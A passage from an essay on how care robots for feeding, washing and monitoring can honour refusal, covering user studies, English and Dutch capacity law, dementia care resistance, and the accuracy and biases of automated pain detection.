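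Twenty-six people without motor impairments compared CRAFTT with a non-adaptive version and did not know which was which. CRAFTT had settled on different behaviour for different people, so one participant preferred it because it was faster and another because it was slower.

Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments from the CRAFTT and WAFFLE studies together. They use "implicit control" to mean that a robot acts by itself but adjusts to people's natural behaviour. Among the relevant responses, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. These figures are a rough guide, because one person coded the comments from each study and some of the researchers had helped to build the systems.

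Unreliable sensing undermined the benefit. When the robot missed a cue, people had to watch it more closely, which brought back the effort the system was supposed to remove. Some people preferred the robots that did not adapt because they were more consistent.

Gupta and colleagues use "sense of control" to mean a person's perception that what they do influences the robot. That perception can be wrong. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". But Gupta and colleagues describe CRAFTT as adjusting the spoon's speed and final distance, so a grimace might slow the spoon without ending the bite. Someone who believed a grimace would stop it could wait too long before calling out.

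One participant in the WAFFLE study felt most in control with the 45-second timer, even though it did not respond to anything they did. The timer left them enough time to chew, drink and talk, whereas with the other two methods they spent most of the meal trying to communicate with the robot. Another participant felt less in control with WAFFLE than with the open-mouth method because they had given no explicit signal, even though only WAFFLE could respond to them throughout the robot's approach.

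People's ratings of how much control they feel are worth collecting, since feeling helpless during a meal is bad in itself, but they cannot show that a person is able to refuse. The WAFFLE trials measured timing and opinions. A more direct test of refusal would ask people to decide against some bites while the spoon was on its way, then count how many of those bites reached them anyway.

This matters most for people who depend on the machine. Gupta and colleagues suggest that disabled users may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot because their alternative is a human carer. They may be right, but designers could then easily take that feeling as evidence of good design when it reflects a lack of alternatives. They sensibly advise considering an explicit safety override, and personal care robots should be required to have one.

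### Warnings, invitations and touch

*An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a robot should say what it is about to do before it touches someone. A robot called Cody wiped the forearm of each of 56 people with a towel. It told half of them what the touch was for beforehand and the other half only afterwards. Within each half, it told some people that it was cleaning their arm and others that it was comforting them.

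People responded better when they thought the robot was cleaning them than when they thought it was comforting them, although the movements were identical. Chen and colleagues were surprised that people also responded better without a spoken warning, and they say the reason remains unclear. The robot's voice may have startled people, and the reach, which took about seven seconds, may have been warning enough.

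This result suggests that a slow, visible approach may be a more comfortable way to let people know what is about to happen than a sudden voice. It does not count against asking permission, because the robot announced its action without asking a question, and the participants had already agreed to take part in an experiment. An experimenter also stood ready with a stop button throughout. When Georgia Tech (2011) announced the study, Charles Kemp, one of the researchers, said that care robots would have to communicate their intentions as well as be safe and effective.

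In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) found a similar preference for practical touch among 163 people who watched videos of a robot with a patient. On a nine-point scale of appropriateness, the viewers rated holding the patient's wrist to take his temperature at 7.3 and a comforting pat at 4.5. The robot did not touch the viewers, so the study shows what people think is proper rather than how the touch feels. A person who agrees to be washed has probably not also agreed to a reassuring pat halfway through.

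In a newer study, *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked beside a humanoid robot. One condition involved no contact. In the others, the robot offered its arm, invited the person to hold its wrist, link arms or rest a forearm on it, and waited until they did. Because the person initiated the contact, they could decline by doing nothing and didn't have to fend off an approaching hand.

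Participants rated resting a forearm 8.9 out of ten, walking without contact 8.6, holding the wrist 8.5 and linking arms 7.4. Linking arms kept people closest to the robot and gave them the least room to move, which may be why they liked it least. The participants were healthy and active, and an experimenter steered the robot from behind, so the trial is weak evidence of how a frail person would get on with an autonomous robot.

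People showed slightly larger skin-conductance responses, a sign of arousal, when they linked arms with the robot or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact. Only the difference from a seated baseline was significant. They liked resting a forearm on the robot best, so a robot that classified such arousal as reluctance might have pulled away from people who were enjoying its support.

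### What disabled people ask for

In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine eating out with a robot's help. The participants wanted several ways to command it, including buttons, a joystick, eye gaze and speech, because what they can manage changes with pain and tiredness. A woman with osteoarthritis said she could press buttons on a good day but might need more help when her hand was sore.

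Participants wanted much less communication from the robot. One said it should "just beep", and another suggested red, yellow and green lights to show what it was about to do. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a spoken warning can be unwelcome. Participants also wanted the robot to check on them periodically, but not often, which is a reason not to ask before every bite.

One participant wanted her aide to be able to correct the robot or explain what she had meant. An aide who knows her may understand her far better than the robot can, but an aide in a hurry may prefer to interpret "no" as "not yet". The robot should therefore let an aide stop it at any time, but not cancel a stop that she requested.

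Some people may not want the machine to do personal care at all. Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, had nine people try a humanoid robot in a simulated home. They valued it for practical tasks but not for personal care. They preferred it to act automatically, though they accepted a remote operator for some tasks. (Operators were secretly controlling the "automatic" robot too.)

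HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a summary of earlier research and focus groups on robot ethics, repeatedly mentions the right to decline. It describes older people who wanted the option to refuse a robot's suggestions, for example about exercise, and people who worried that robots would become "bossy". In one study of rules for care robots, participants rejected physical restraint outright but accepted repeated medication reminders.

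The studies are small, and Kashyap and colleagues asked about imagined robots, so they don't amount to a survey of what disabled people want. But the requests are consistent enough to suggest that no single design will suit everyone, or even one person all day.

### When a pleasant manner wins compliance

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot's smiles and hesitant gestures are a problem because they trigger social instincts that people find hard to resist, even when they know that the robot feels nothing. If a robot seems considerate because it hesitates before touching someone, that person might let it continue to avoid being rude, as they would with a polite nurse.

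In one experiment, people did menial tasks after hearing that they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to go on, and almost half obeyed. Some said they did not think the robot could respond to anything unexpected. So those who obeyed may have done so partly because of social pressure and partly because arguing with a machine seemed pointless.

Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that studies like theirs often use staged behaviour that would be implausible in practice. Their task also did not involve care, so "almost half" does not estimate how many people would give in to a bathing robot. Still, someone who needs a wash has more reason to give in than a volunteer doing a boring job. Touch may add to the effect, since Mazursky and colleagues found that viewers rated a robot as slightly warmer and more competent when it touched the patient.

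Removing the robot's hesitation would make matters worse, because the pause gives people time to object. But the objection must be able to change what the robot does. Pausing with a spoon is a real offer only if the robot withdraws it when the person turns away. If the spoon always continues to the mouth, the pause just makes the robot look considerate. Berzuk and colleagues describe a related problem, a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back.

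The objection is strongest after someone has said no. The robot should not then plead, sound disappointed or give reasons to continue. If it needs to check what the person meant, it should ask once, in words that make stopping as easy to choose as continuing.

### Software that coaches or monitors

When software provides the care, the person needs to be able to stop a conversation or an observation. A program that coaches someone through exercises can ask before each one and should wait if the person doesn't answer. A daily medication reminder relies on standing permission. Repeating it is reasonable if the person may not have heard, but repeating it after a clear "no" puts pressure on them.

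The program also needs to distinguish between kinds of refusal. "Not now" calls for a delay, "I don't want that pill" refuses a dose, and "stop reminding me" ends permission for reminders altogether. A program with only a "dismiss" button treats all three the same way, so a person who no longer wants reminders has to keep dismissing them.

Implicit cues can also help. Someone who walks away or starts giving one-word answers may have had enough, and a coaching program does little harm if it pauses by mistake. But it should ask before it pauses reminders for an urgent medicine, because stopping those could do a great deal of harm.

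Consent to observation is harder to keep current because people can forget they are being observed. A spoon coming towards the face prompts a decision each time, whereas a sensor under the mattress does not. A person who has not objected after three months may simply have forgotten the sensor. Standing permission is therefore weaker for monitoring than for touch, but asking again is less of a burden because once a month might be enough. The program should also ask whenever it begins to record something new or share what it records with someone else.

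Monitoring needs an explicit off switch that the person can find and use, because a system that relies on implicit cues can notice that someone dislikes being watched only by continuing to watch them. The switch has to turn off every sensor it appears to turn off. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot can close its eyes while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording, which would lead people to drop their guard while they are still being recorded. Switching off a sensor doesn't delete earlier recordings, so the person also needs a separate way to have those deleted.

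Equipment that someone accepts for one purpose can easily be used for another. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest that WAFFLE's glasses and throat microphone could also track how much a person eats or detect choking. Both uses could be helpful, but a woman who agreed to wear the devices so that the robot would wait while she chewed has not agreed to a record of her meals. She should be able to refuse the record and still have the robot feed her.

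## Refusal by people who lack capacity or cannot speak

In English law, the right to end care partway belongs to people with capacity. Many people who need the most help with washing and eating have dementia and may lack capacity. Others understand what is happening but cannot speak or move enough to object. A woman with dementia may fight off a wash because she thinks a stranger is attacking her. A man paralysed by a stroke may want the wash to stop but have no obvious way to show it. A robot needs to respond to both, but for different reasons.

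### Judging capacity during an act

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a specific decision when it needs to be made. According to the Department of Health, to make a decision a person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate the decision, for example by blinking or squeezing a hand.

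A woman may have capacity to refuse a wash but not an operation, and may have it in the morning but not when she is exhausted at night. Carers must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a choice that seems foolish is enough to establish this.

Checking these abilities normally takes a conversation, but halfway through a wash the woman may be wet, undressed and frightened, and the carer has seconds to decide what to do. The carer can learn little about these abilities from her behaviour. She might push the cloth away because she would rather be dirty than cold, or because she does not know what the cloth is.

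Paragraph 46 of the Department's 2009 guide says that in this situation the practitioner should try to establish whether the person can, at that time, withdraw the consent they gave. If they cannot, and only then, it may sometimes be right to continue in their best interests, but staff should not treat capacity lost to pain or panic as an excuse to ignore distress.

Without that warning, staff could disregard a patient's screams by reasoning that she is too upset to have capacity. Under paragraph 46, her screams count even if they have no legal force as a refusal, and they may be the best evidence anyone has that continuing is not in her best interests.

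### Force under English and Dutch law

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person's best interests include more than health and cleanliness. Whoever decides for her must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, consult the people who care for her where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would work. If she has always hated showers, that counts against giving her one now.

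The Act defines restraint broadly, as using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or restricting their movement whether or not they resist. A carer who restrains someone must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Holding a man's wrists to finish shaving him would be hard to justify on this test, though briefly holding his hand away from an open wound might not be. By this definition, a robot that keeps gripping a person's arm while they pull against it is using force.

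English law leaves much of this judgement to the carer in the room, whereas Dutch law makes carers consult others first. *Caregivers' Experiences With Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals With Dementia* (Jonker, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle of the Dutch Care and Coercion Act as "No, unless": carers may not give care that a person without capacity resists, unless leaving it undone would lead to serious harm. They must look for a way to give the care that the person will accept. If that fails, they meet colleagues from other professions, who must agree that the risk is serious and that no other option remains. Even then, the care must be proportionate, as uninvasive as possible, effective, and no longer than necessary.

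The Dutch procedure is attractive for robots because nobody has to decide whether to use force in the middle of a wash. But Jonker and colleagues interviewed 32 dentists, nurses, doctors and other care workers, who disagreed about what the terms mean. Some thought rubbing a toothbrush over someone's closed lips until they opened was coercion, while others called it communication. A dental hygienist thought a year without brushing was serious harm, but a geriatric specialist thought someone with a year to live could do without it.

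Several interviewees also said that colleagues used the law as an excuse to give up on mouth care quickly, without looking for a gentler way to do it. A robot that stopped at every objection and told nobody would cause the same neglect.

### Assent, dissent and process consent

People who cannot legally consent can still show whether they accept what is happening. Assent is agreement shown by a person who may lack capacity, such as opening her mouth for a spoon, and dissent is objection, such as clamping it shut.

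Jan Dewing, a nurse and researcher, developed a method called process consent for research with people who have dementia. In the version she published in 2007, the researcher first learns from relatives, staff and observation how the person usually shows contentment, unease and refusal. The researcher then considers what the person can decide, seeks their initial agreement, and keeps checking for it throughout. Afterwards, the researcher tells the carers about any concerns and makes sure the person has support.

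A care robot could use the same method. Its installers would have to ask people who know the woman how she says no, because a hum that means pleasure in one person may mean fear in another. They should be careful about letting the robot learn her normal behaviour from recordings alone. If she has been miserable at every bath for a year, the robot could treat misery as her baseline and respond only when she is worse than usual.

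In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Supreme Court gave more legal weight to the assent and dissent of people who lack capacity to decide on their living arrangements. The case was about where people live rather than personal care such as washing. The judges held unanimously that someone who lacks this capacity can still give or withhold valid consent to confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings, if she is aware enough to know and communicate whether she is happy where she is living. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer that she consents.

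A person's objections can now be strong evidence that they are deprived of their liberty. In October 2026, Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* reported a case in which a person's complaints about a curfew helped to show this. But a person who validly consents is not deprived of liberty, so someone who seems content can now be taken to consent and lose the safeguards that apply to people who are. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm. A robot that treated calm as assent would raise a similar worry, because it would give the least protection to people who have become quiet and withdrawn.

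### How often people resist, and how often carers use force

Refusal is common in advanced dementia. For *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (2022), Backhouse, Killett and colleagues asked family carers and care-home staff in England about 13 kinds of refusal, such as clamping the jaw or pushing the carer away. In 88 of 129 cases, the carer had seen at least one kind in the past month. In *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (2014), Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 20% to 40% of residents with dementia hit, kick, scream or behave similarly when being bathed. Resistance may be even more common during mouth care. *Decision-Making concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Older Individuals with Dementia* cites a survey of 86 Swedish nursing-home staff, 97% of whom had met resistance to it.

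In the English survey, people who were more agitated or more dependent on help refused more. Carers with dementia training reported about as many refusals as those without. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot establish causes. The agitation questionnaire also counts pushing, which can be a form of refusal, so the two measures may overlap.

Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, used 71 sources to examine why people refuse care and what makes it acceptable. People may refuse because the carer works too fast, does not listen or talks to them like a child. They may also refuse because they are in pain, are hungry or do not recognise the carer. They were more likely to accept help when they trusted the carer and felt safe, which depended partly on having some control.

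Washing the hair, armpits, genitals or feet is especially likely to set off resistance, and so is starting without saying what is about to happen. Chen and colleagues' volunteers responded better when a robot touched them without a spoken warning, but they did not have dementia, so it would be risky to design a dementia-care robot around their preference.

Estimates of how often carers override resistance vary widely. *Involuntary Treatment in Dementia Care at Home* (Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues, 2020) analysed two surveys covering 844 people with dementia in the Netherlands and Belgium. It found that 51% received involuntary treatment, meaning care that they resisted or that went against their wishes. About 42% of the whole group (83% of those treated involuntarily) received "non-consensual care". *The Use of Involuntary Treatment Among Nursing Home Residents in the Netherlands* (Biesmans,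 Hameleers and colleagues, 2024) found involuntary treatment in 30% of its sample. Only about 3% of the sample (a tenth of those treated involuntarily) received non-consensual care, such as forced washing or hidden medicines. Most of the other involuntary treatment was physical restraint, including bedrails.

It seems unlikely that people at home have care forced on them fourteen times as often as people in nursing homes. Part of the gap may be due to how non-consensual care was defined. *Implementation and effectiveness of an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment* defines it as any care that "limits the organization of a person’s own life", which could cover far more than washing someone who is struggling. The nursing-home sample also included people with physical impairments and no dementia. Neither survey shows how often a carer kept washing someone who was fighting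 it.

For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 carers, most of whom described backing off or changing the task when someone refused care. Staff at one home left a man sitting in wet clothes because they expected extreme violence if they tried to change him. This upset them, but when they tried again later "it was fine". One family told staff to let a man grow a beard if shaving distressed him.

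Two family carers continued anyway. One, a daughter, described cutting a woman's nails as fast as she could while the woman told her it hurt. Carers who do worse probably don't volunteer for interviews.

### The bathing trial

If people often resist because of how carers wash them, a gentler method should reduce their distress. Philip Sloane and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2004, with 69 residents of 15 American nursing homes who had dementia and became agitated when bathed. Some residents had their usual baths, while others had "person-centred showering", in which staff adapted the shower to the resident's comfort and preferences.

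A third group had towel baths. Bathing Without Battle's *Bathing Techniques* describes how the person lies in bed under a large, warm, moist towel that contains no-rinse soap while the carer washes and massages them through it. The person stays warm and covered, and nobody has to lift them into a shower chair.

The researchers filmed the baths and scored the residents' behaviour. Gozalo and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showering and 60% with the towel bath, compared with 7% in the usual-care group. Signs of discomfort also fell with both methods, and fell further with the towel bath. These improvements did not come from washing less of the body.

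These percentages compare each group with its own earlier baths. The direct comparison between groups is less certain because each had only about 24 people. NICE, England's health guideline body, calculated that comparison in *Dementia* (2017). Residents who had towel baths spent 11 percentage points less of the bath agitated or aggressive than those with usual care, with a plausible range from 24 points less to 1 point more. For person-centred showering, the difference was 9 points less, with a range from 23 less to 6 more. NICE rated the evidence for both as low quality. The methods probably help, but the trial was too small to show how much.

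Gozalo and colleagues then studied six New York nursing homes that trained their own staff in these methods. Among the 116 residents observed throughout, verbal aggression or protest fell from 19.7% of bath time to 16.4%. Physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, though this drop could be due to chance. The effects were smaller than in Sloane's trial, but the residents were more varied and the training took less work from the researchers. Baths also became about a minute and a half shorter, so gentler care did not take more staff time.

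Warmth and patience may matter more than the equipment. The systematic review *How does washing without water perform compared to the traditional bed bath* describes a high-quality study in which washing people without water did not change how much they resisted.

A robot could be built to keep someone covered and warm, work slowly and wash the feet last, but teaching it to recognise a protest would be harder. When observers in Gozalo's study practised scoring baths, their agreement was 0.85 for grabbing the carer but only 0.27 for calling for help or protesting, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second score was low partly because some observers classed the same sounds as yelling. Developers who label recordings to train a robot will face the same problem.

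*Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) objects to the aim of the training. It analyses the video developed from the bathing research and finds that the video treats refusal as a fault in technique, never as a reason to leave someone unwashed. In one scene, a resident says she does not want a bath, so the aide offers a "wash up" instead and she accepts. The narrator calls this skilful, but in Morris and colleagues' view the decision to wash her had already been made and only the method was left open. They also note that the original trials have been criticised for failing to obtain informed consent from people with dementia.

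The aide's offer may have been a good one, since the resident might have dreaded the tub but not minded a flannel. But Morris and colleagues are right that fewer protests do not prove agreement. If engineers reward a robot for baths without protest, it might learn to be gentle, or it might learn to distract people and wear them down. Engineers should also record how often a refusal led to no wash at all, because if that never happens, residents have no real way to refuse.

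### People who understand but cannot easily signal

A person who cannot speak may have full capacity. The Department of Health expects staff to take all practical steps to help people make and communicate their own decisions. For someone who cannot speak, this means finding a signal they can make reliably and agreeing on its meaning before care starts.

The right signal depends on the impairment. Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke, and some people with it say "yes" when they mean "no". Pictures, a thumbs-up or a push on a red card may be more reliable than words. Someone paralysed below the neck may be able to speak clearly or press a switch with their head. In locked-in syndrome, a person is conscious but can move almost nothing, though most can still blink and move their eyes up and down. They might look up for "yes" and down for "stop". A single blink is a poor signal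 because people also blink involuntarily.

A spasm can look like a deliberate push, and it can also hide one. It helps if the person signals with a part of the body that the spasms usually spare. The robot could also require the person to hold the signal for a second, but this would delay every intended stop by a second. Pausing whenever the person jerks is often better, since the spasm may hurt or make the next movement unsafe.

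*Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* (Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers filmed ten conscious patients who could not speak because they were on ventilators. To get attention, the patients waved, clicked their tongues, banged on the bed, or breathed heavily to set off the ventilator's alarm. Staff had to notice the signal and then work out what it meant, a process that could exhaust the patient. Communication aids rarely helped. The researchers identified 142 small decisions about care, and staff made more than half of them without asking the patient.

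The case for pausing first and asking afterwards is especially strong for people who cannot speak, because they might otherwise have to spell out "stop" while the washing continues. A robot should pause, where that is safe, whenever the person tries to get its attention.

The robot also has to be able to detect the signal throughout care. A cloth over the eyes hides an upward look, and turning someone onto their side may take their face out of the camera's view. Before each stage, the robot should check that it can detect the signal, and it should pause if it no longer can. For someone who needs several seconds to object, the robot should work in short steps and wait for a "yes" between them. Frequent questions may be this person's only chance to refuse, though many people find them tiresome.

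### Dissent as a veto or as evidence

There are two views of what a carer should do when a person without capacity still objects after the carer has tried a gentler approach. On one view, dissent is a temporary veto, so the carer should stop, whatever the person's reasons, and may try again later. On the other, dissent is evidence about the person's interests, and the carer should weigh it against the harm of leaving the care undone.

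The veto protects people from carers who overestimate how urgent a task is because they want to finish it. It also protects trust, since a forced wash today may make tomorrow's harder. But a woman who cannot understand what an infection is has not chosen to risk one. If a push from her always stops the wash, her carers may neglect her in the name of respecting her refusal.

Suppose faeces have soaked through the dressing on a woman's pressure sore, and she hits out when anyone touches it. Whether her carers treat her refusal as a strict veto or as evidence, they should first stop, treat her pain, and try again in half an hour with a carer she likes. If she has refused four times by the evening, a strict veto would leave the wound dirty overnight, and perhaps for days. Carers who treat her refusal as evidence could decide that one of them should hold her hand while a nurse quickly changes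 the dressing. That seems the better answer, because the harm is serious and grows with every hour.

The balance of risks favours treating refusal of a meal as a veto, because missing one lunch does most people little harm, whereas pushing food into the mouth of someone who is resisting could choke them. If a person refuses food for several days, their carers need to find out why. The person may have a sore mouth, trouble swallowing or depression, and pressing them to eat won't treat any of these.

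If a woman refuses a tablet, missing a vitamin hardly matters, but missing an epilepsy drug could cause a seizure. Forcing a tablet into her mouth is dangerous, so carers may be tempted to crush it into jam. This is awkward for the view that her dissent is a veto, because she may eat the jam happily and show no dissent. For her refusal to mean anything, it must apply to the tablet itself as well as to the way it was offered. People who weigh her dissent as evidence might approve of hiding an essential drug after a doctor, a pharmacist and her family have considered it. A robot should never decide on its own to hide a drug.

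It may be best for the robot to follow one view and people the other. The robot should treat dissent as a veto on what it is doing. People can then weigh whether the care has to go ahead, since they can examine the wound, consult others and answer for the decision. The robot must tell them what it left undone, or the veto will lead to the neglect that Jonker's interviewees described.

### Should a machine judge capacity?

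A robot should pause when someone refuses care, whether or not that person has capacity. Capacity affects what happens after the pause. An automatic estimate of it would therefore be useful mainly as a reason to carry on, which is the use that paragraph 46 warns against. Software that estimated understanding from speech could also easily classify a man with aphasia, wrongly, as not knowing what he was refusing.

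A robot should have no "lacks capacity" setting that makes it less responsive to objections. Such a setting would apply one judgement to every task at all times, while the Mental Capacity Act requires a separate judgement about each decision when it arises.

The main argument for letting the robot decide is that nobody else may be there. A man with dementia who lives alone might refuse to let a robot change his wet clothes at 3 a.m., and a nurse might take an hour to arrive. But the robot can offer him a blanket in the meantime, wait, and ask once more in a different way. If a task cannot safely wait for a human, the robot should not start it when no human can come in time.

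Calling someone does not guarantee a good decision, because a tired aide may glance at the screen and press "resume". The robot can help by reporting what it was doing, what the man did and what he had accepted earlier, which is evidence of his capacity and his interests. If people decide that the care must go ahead against his resistance, they should do it themselves, not leave it to the robot, because restraint has to remain necessary and proportionate from moment to moment and a person holding his arm can feel when to let go.

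## Discomfort, and how well machines detect it

A robot that could detect discomfort could ease off before the person spoke. But people often feel pain without wanting the robot to stop, or want it to stop without feeling pain, so a robot that treated every sign of pain as a refusal would make mistakes even if it detected pain perfectly.

People sometimes accept pain during care, as when a man with a stiff shoulder winces during a wash but wants it finished. They may also want to stop when nothing hurts. A woman may tell a robot to stop washing her because she is embarrassed or her sister has arrived. *Improving Clinical Practice* (2015), a review of dental care for patients with a history of sexual violence, describes feeling safe as critical for them, and several of the studies it covers suggest asking for consent before each step. A pain detector would give no warning if an examination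 frightened such a patient without causing pain.

The absence of pain should therefore never count against someone who says "stop".

### What a machine can measure

| Signal | What it measures | Rough delay | What confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | How hard the machine presses | Milliseconds | Sore skin, which hurts at low force; the person shifting their weight |
| Voice | Words, groans, cries | About a second | Television, other people, habitual humming or groaning |
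| Face | Movements of the brow, eyes, nose and mouth | A second or two | Talking, laughing, facial paralysis, a towel or robot arm in the way |
| Muscle activity | Electrical signals as a muscle tenses | A fraction of a second | Spasms, shivering, ordinary effort |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, a sign of arousal | One to three seconds | Heat, wet skin, surprise, pleasure |
| Self-report | What the person says they feel | As long as they need to answer | Aphasia, tiredness, reluctance to complain |

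Contact force is the quickest signal to measure, but it measures the robot's action rather than the person's discomfort. A cloth dragged across a pressure sore can hurt at a small fraction of the force that would hurt healthy skin. Force measurements are most useful for enforcing a limit that the robot never exceeds, set lower wherever the person is sore.

A microphone can still pick up sound when someone's face is turned away or under a towel. Muscle and skin sensors usually need contacts on the body, which are awkward in a bath. Arousal is also an ambiguous sign of discomfort because it can accompany pleasure, as Leven and colleagues' walking trial suggested.

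Cameras can estimate pain without sensors touching the skin. *Cross-spectral fusion of thermal and RGB imaging for objective pain estimation* (2026) combined a thermal camera with an ordinary colour one to estimate pain in 80 adults. The thermal camera cost about $10,000, and the room had to stay between 21 and 23°C. The researchers had not tried the method in home care, and it would be hard to use in a steamy bathroom.

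Clinicians treat self-report as the best evidence of pain. It is also the only signal in the table that can directly convey whether the person accepts the pain. Automated detection matters most for people who cannot report pain reliably, many of whom have dementia. Most research on detecting pain in this group focuses on the face.

### Reading pain from the face

Psychologists score pain by how far particular facial muscles move. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard index that adds four numbers. Three of them run from 0 to 5: the score for a lowered brow, the higher of the scores for raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, and the higher of the scores for a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. The fourth is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open, so the total runs from 0 to 16.

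Other expressions use some of the same muscles as pain. Taati and colleagues used image-generating software to make 5,355 pairs of faces, each with one neutral picture and one showing either pain or something else, such as talking or laughing. A commercial program gave neutral faces an average pain score of 2.9, faces showing other expressions 4.3 and faces in pain 6.7. This overlap is a particular problem for feeding robots, because people talk and chew during meals.

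One detector developed for older people compares each video frame with a neutral picture of the same person, so that wrinkles or a lopsided mouth affect the result less. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, a review, reports that the detector had an AUROC of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for people without. The AUROC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen painful frame a higher score than a randomly chosen painless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The test recordings included older people undergoing potentially painful physiotherapy movements.

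Those recordings showed real patients, but the researchers analysed them afterwards. Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025) ran the first live test of such a system, described in *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*. Older people living in the community underwent three safe laboratory tasks involving painful heat or cold. The system worked better on intense expressions than on slight ones, and better for women than for men, although their average pain scores were similar. Taati and colleagues say that trials of the detector are now under way in four Canadian nursing homes.

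Results from hospitals vary. *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit analysis* (2022) used smartphone videos of 255 Thai patients with chronic pain. The best program sorted them into mild, moderate and severe pain correctly 58% of the time, which the researchers did not consider robust. *Classification of pain expression images in elderly with hip fractures* (2024) had more success with 182 patients who had recently broken a hip. Its program's agreement with clinicians was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fresh injuries may produce clearer expressions than chronic pain. The hip-fracture researchers also discarded 28 of their 300 videos because the lighting was too dim, which a robot working at night could not do.

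### Pain software in everyday care

Care homes already make large-scale use of PainChek, an app that scans a person's face for three seconds and looks for nine facial signs of pain. A staff member then works through a checklist of 33 other signs, such as sounds and movements, and the app adds up the signs from both steps. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* (2026) analysed more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents over about five years. That is about 24 per resident, so the app provides occasional checks rather than continuous monitoring.

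*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients with dementia* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared the PainChek app with PAINAD, a short checklist that relies entirely on a human observer. Among 63 patients in London, the correlation between the two scores was 0.53 when patients were at rest and 0.79 after they moved, for example from bed to chair. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell exactly together.

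The two tools often disagreed about whether a patient was in pain. After movement, PAINAD indicated pain in 51% of patients, while 33% of PainChek assessments indicated pain. The patients' actual pain was unknown, so we cannot tell from the study which tool was more accurate. The researchers were also not present during personal care, when a bathing robot would need to detect pain.

Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, tested the app on 103 residents of American nursing homes. Its ratings matched a human-scored scale 92.7% of the time for no pain, but only 69.1% for mild pain. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. In both studies a person supplied most of the score, so neither shows what the face scan could do alone.

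PainChek's checklist also counts resisting care as a sign of pain. This makes sense for a nurse deciding whether to offer a painkiller, because pain is a common reason for resisting. It would be a poor rule for a robot washing someone, because if she pushed it away, the robot might raise her pain score and wash her more gently instead of stopping.

*Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (2025), a review of the research, found that people still do most of the observing and that computer vision had assessed only a few of the known signs. Software that tracks a person's pain from second to second while a machine washes or feeds them is still largely untested in care homes.

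### Older faces and faces changed by illness

Many programs begin by locating fixed points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven methods for this on pictures of 86 older people, 42 of whom had dementia. They counted a result as a success if the points were close enough to the ones a human had marked.

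In pictures of people facing the camera, every method did worse on people with dementia than on healthy older people. The method that did best on healthy older people succeeded on 92% of their pictures but only 70% of the pictures of people with dementia. The gap was wider around the mouth, eyes and nose, which matter for recognising pain, than around the jaw and brows. Retraining the software on pictures of older people improved results for both groups, but a gap remained.

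Taati and colleagues ran the neutral-picture detector on their generated faces and found an age gap. The detector scored 0.73 on young faces, 0.66 on old faces, and 0.62 on old East Asian faces. Part of the fall from 0.86 may be due to the pictures, which software generated from written descriptions. But the expressions were clear to humans, since two people who labelled the pictures got about 95% of the expressions right.

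Sometimes the software cannot find a face at all. The commercial program that Taati and colleagues used failed on 6.8% of old faces and 1.2% of young ones. It failed on 12.4% of faces in pain, which a care robot most needs to detect, and 1.2% of neutral faces. It failed on 30% of Black faces in pain. These were sharp portraits, nearly all taken from the front, and a robot leaning over a bed would rarely get such a good view.

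More varied training data may help. Adding the generated old faces to real training data improved pain detection in real older people by 2.4 percentage points on another accuracy measure. It is less clear that data can solve the problem for someone whose face barely moves after a stroke. A robot should at least distinguish "no pain found" from "no face found", and treat the second as a lost signal.

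### What a signal does for dental patients

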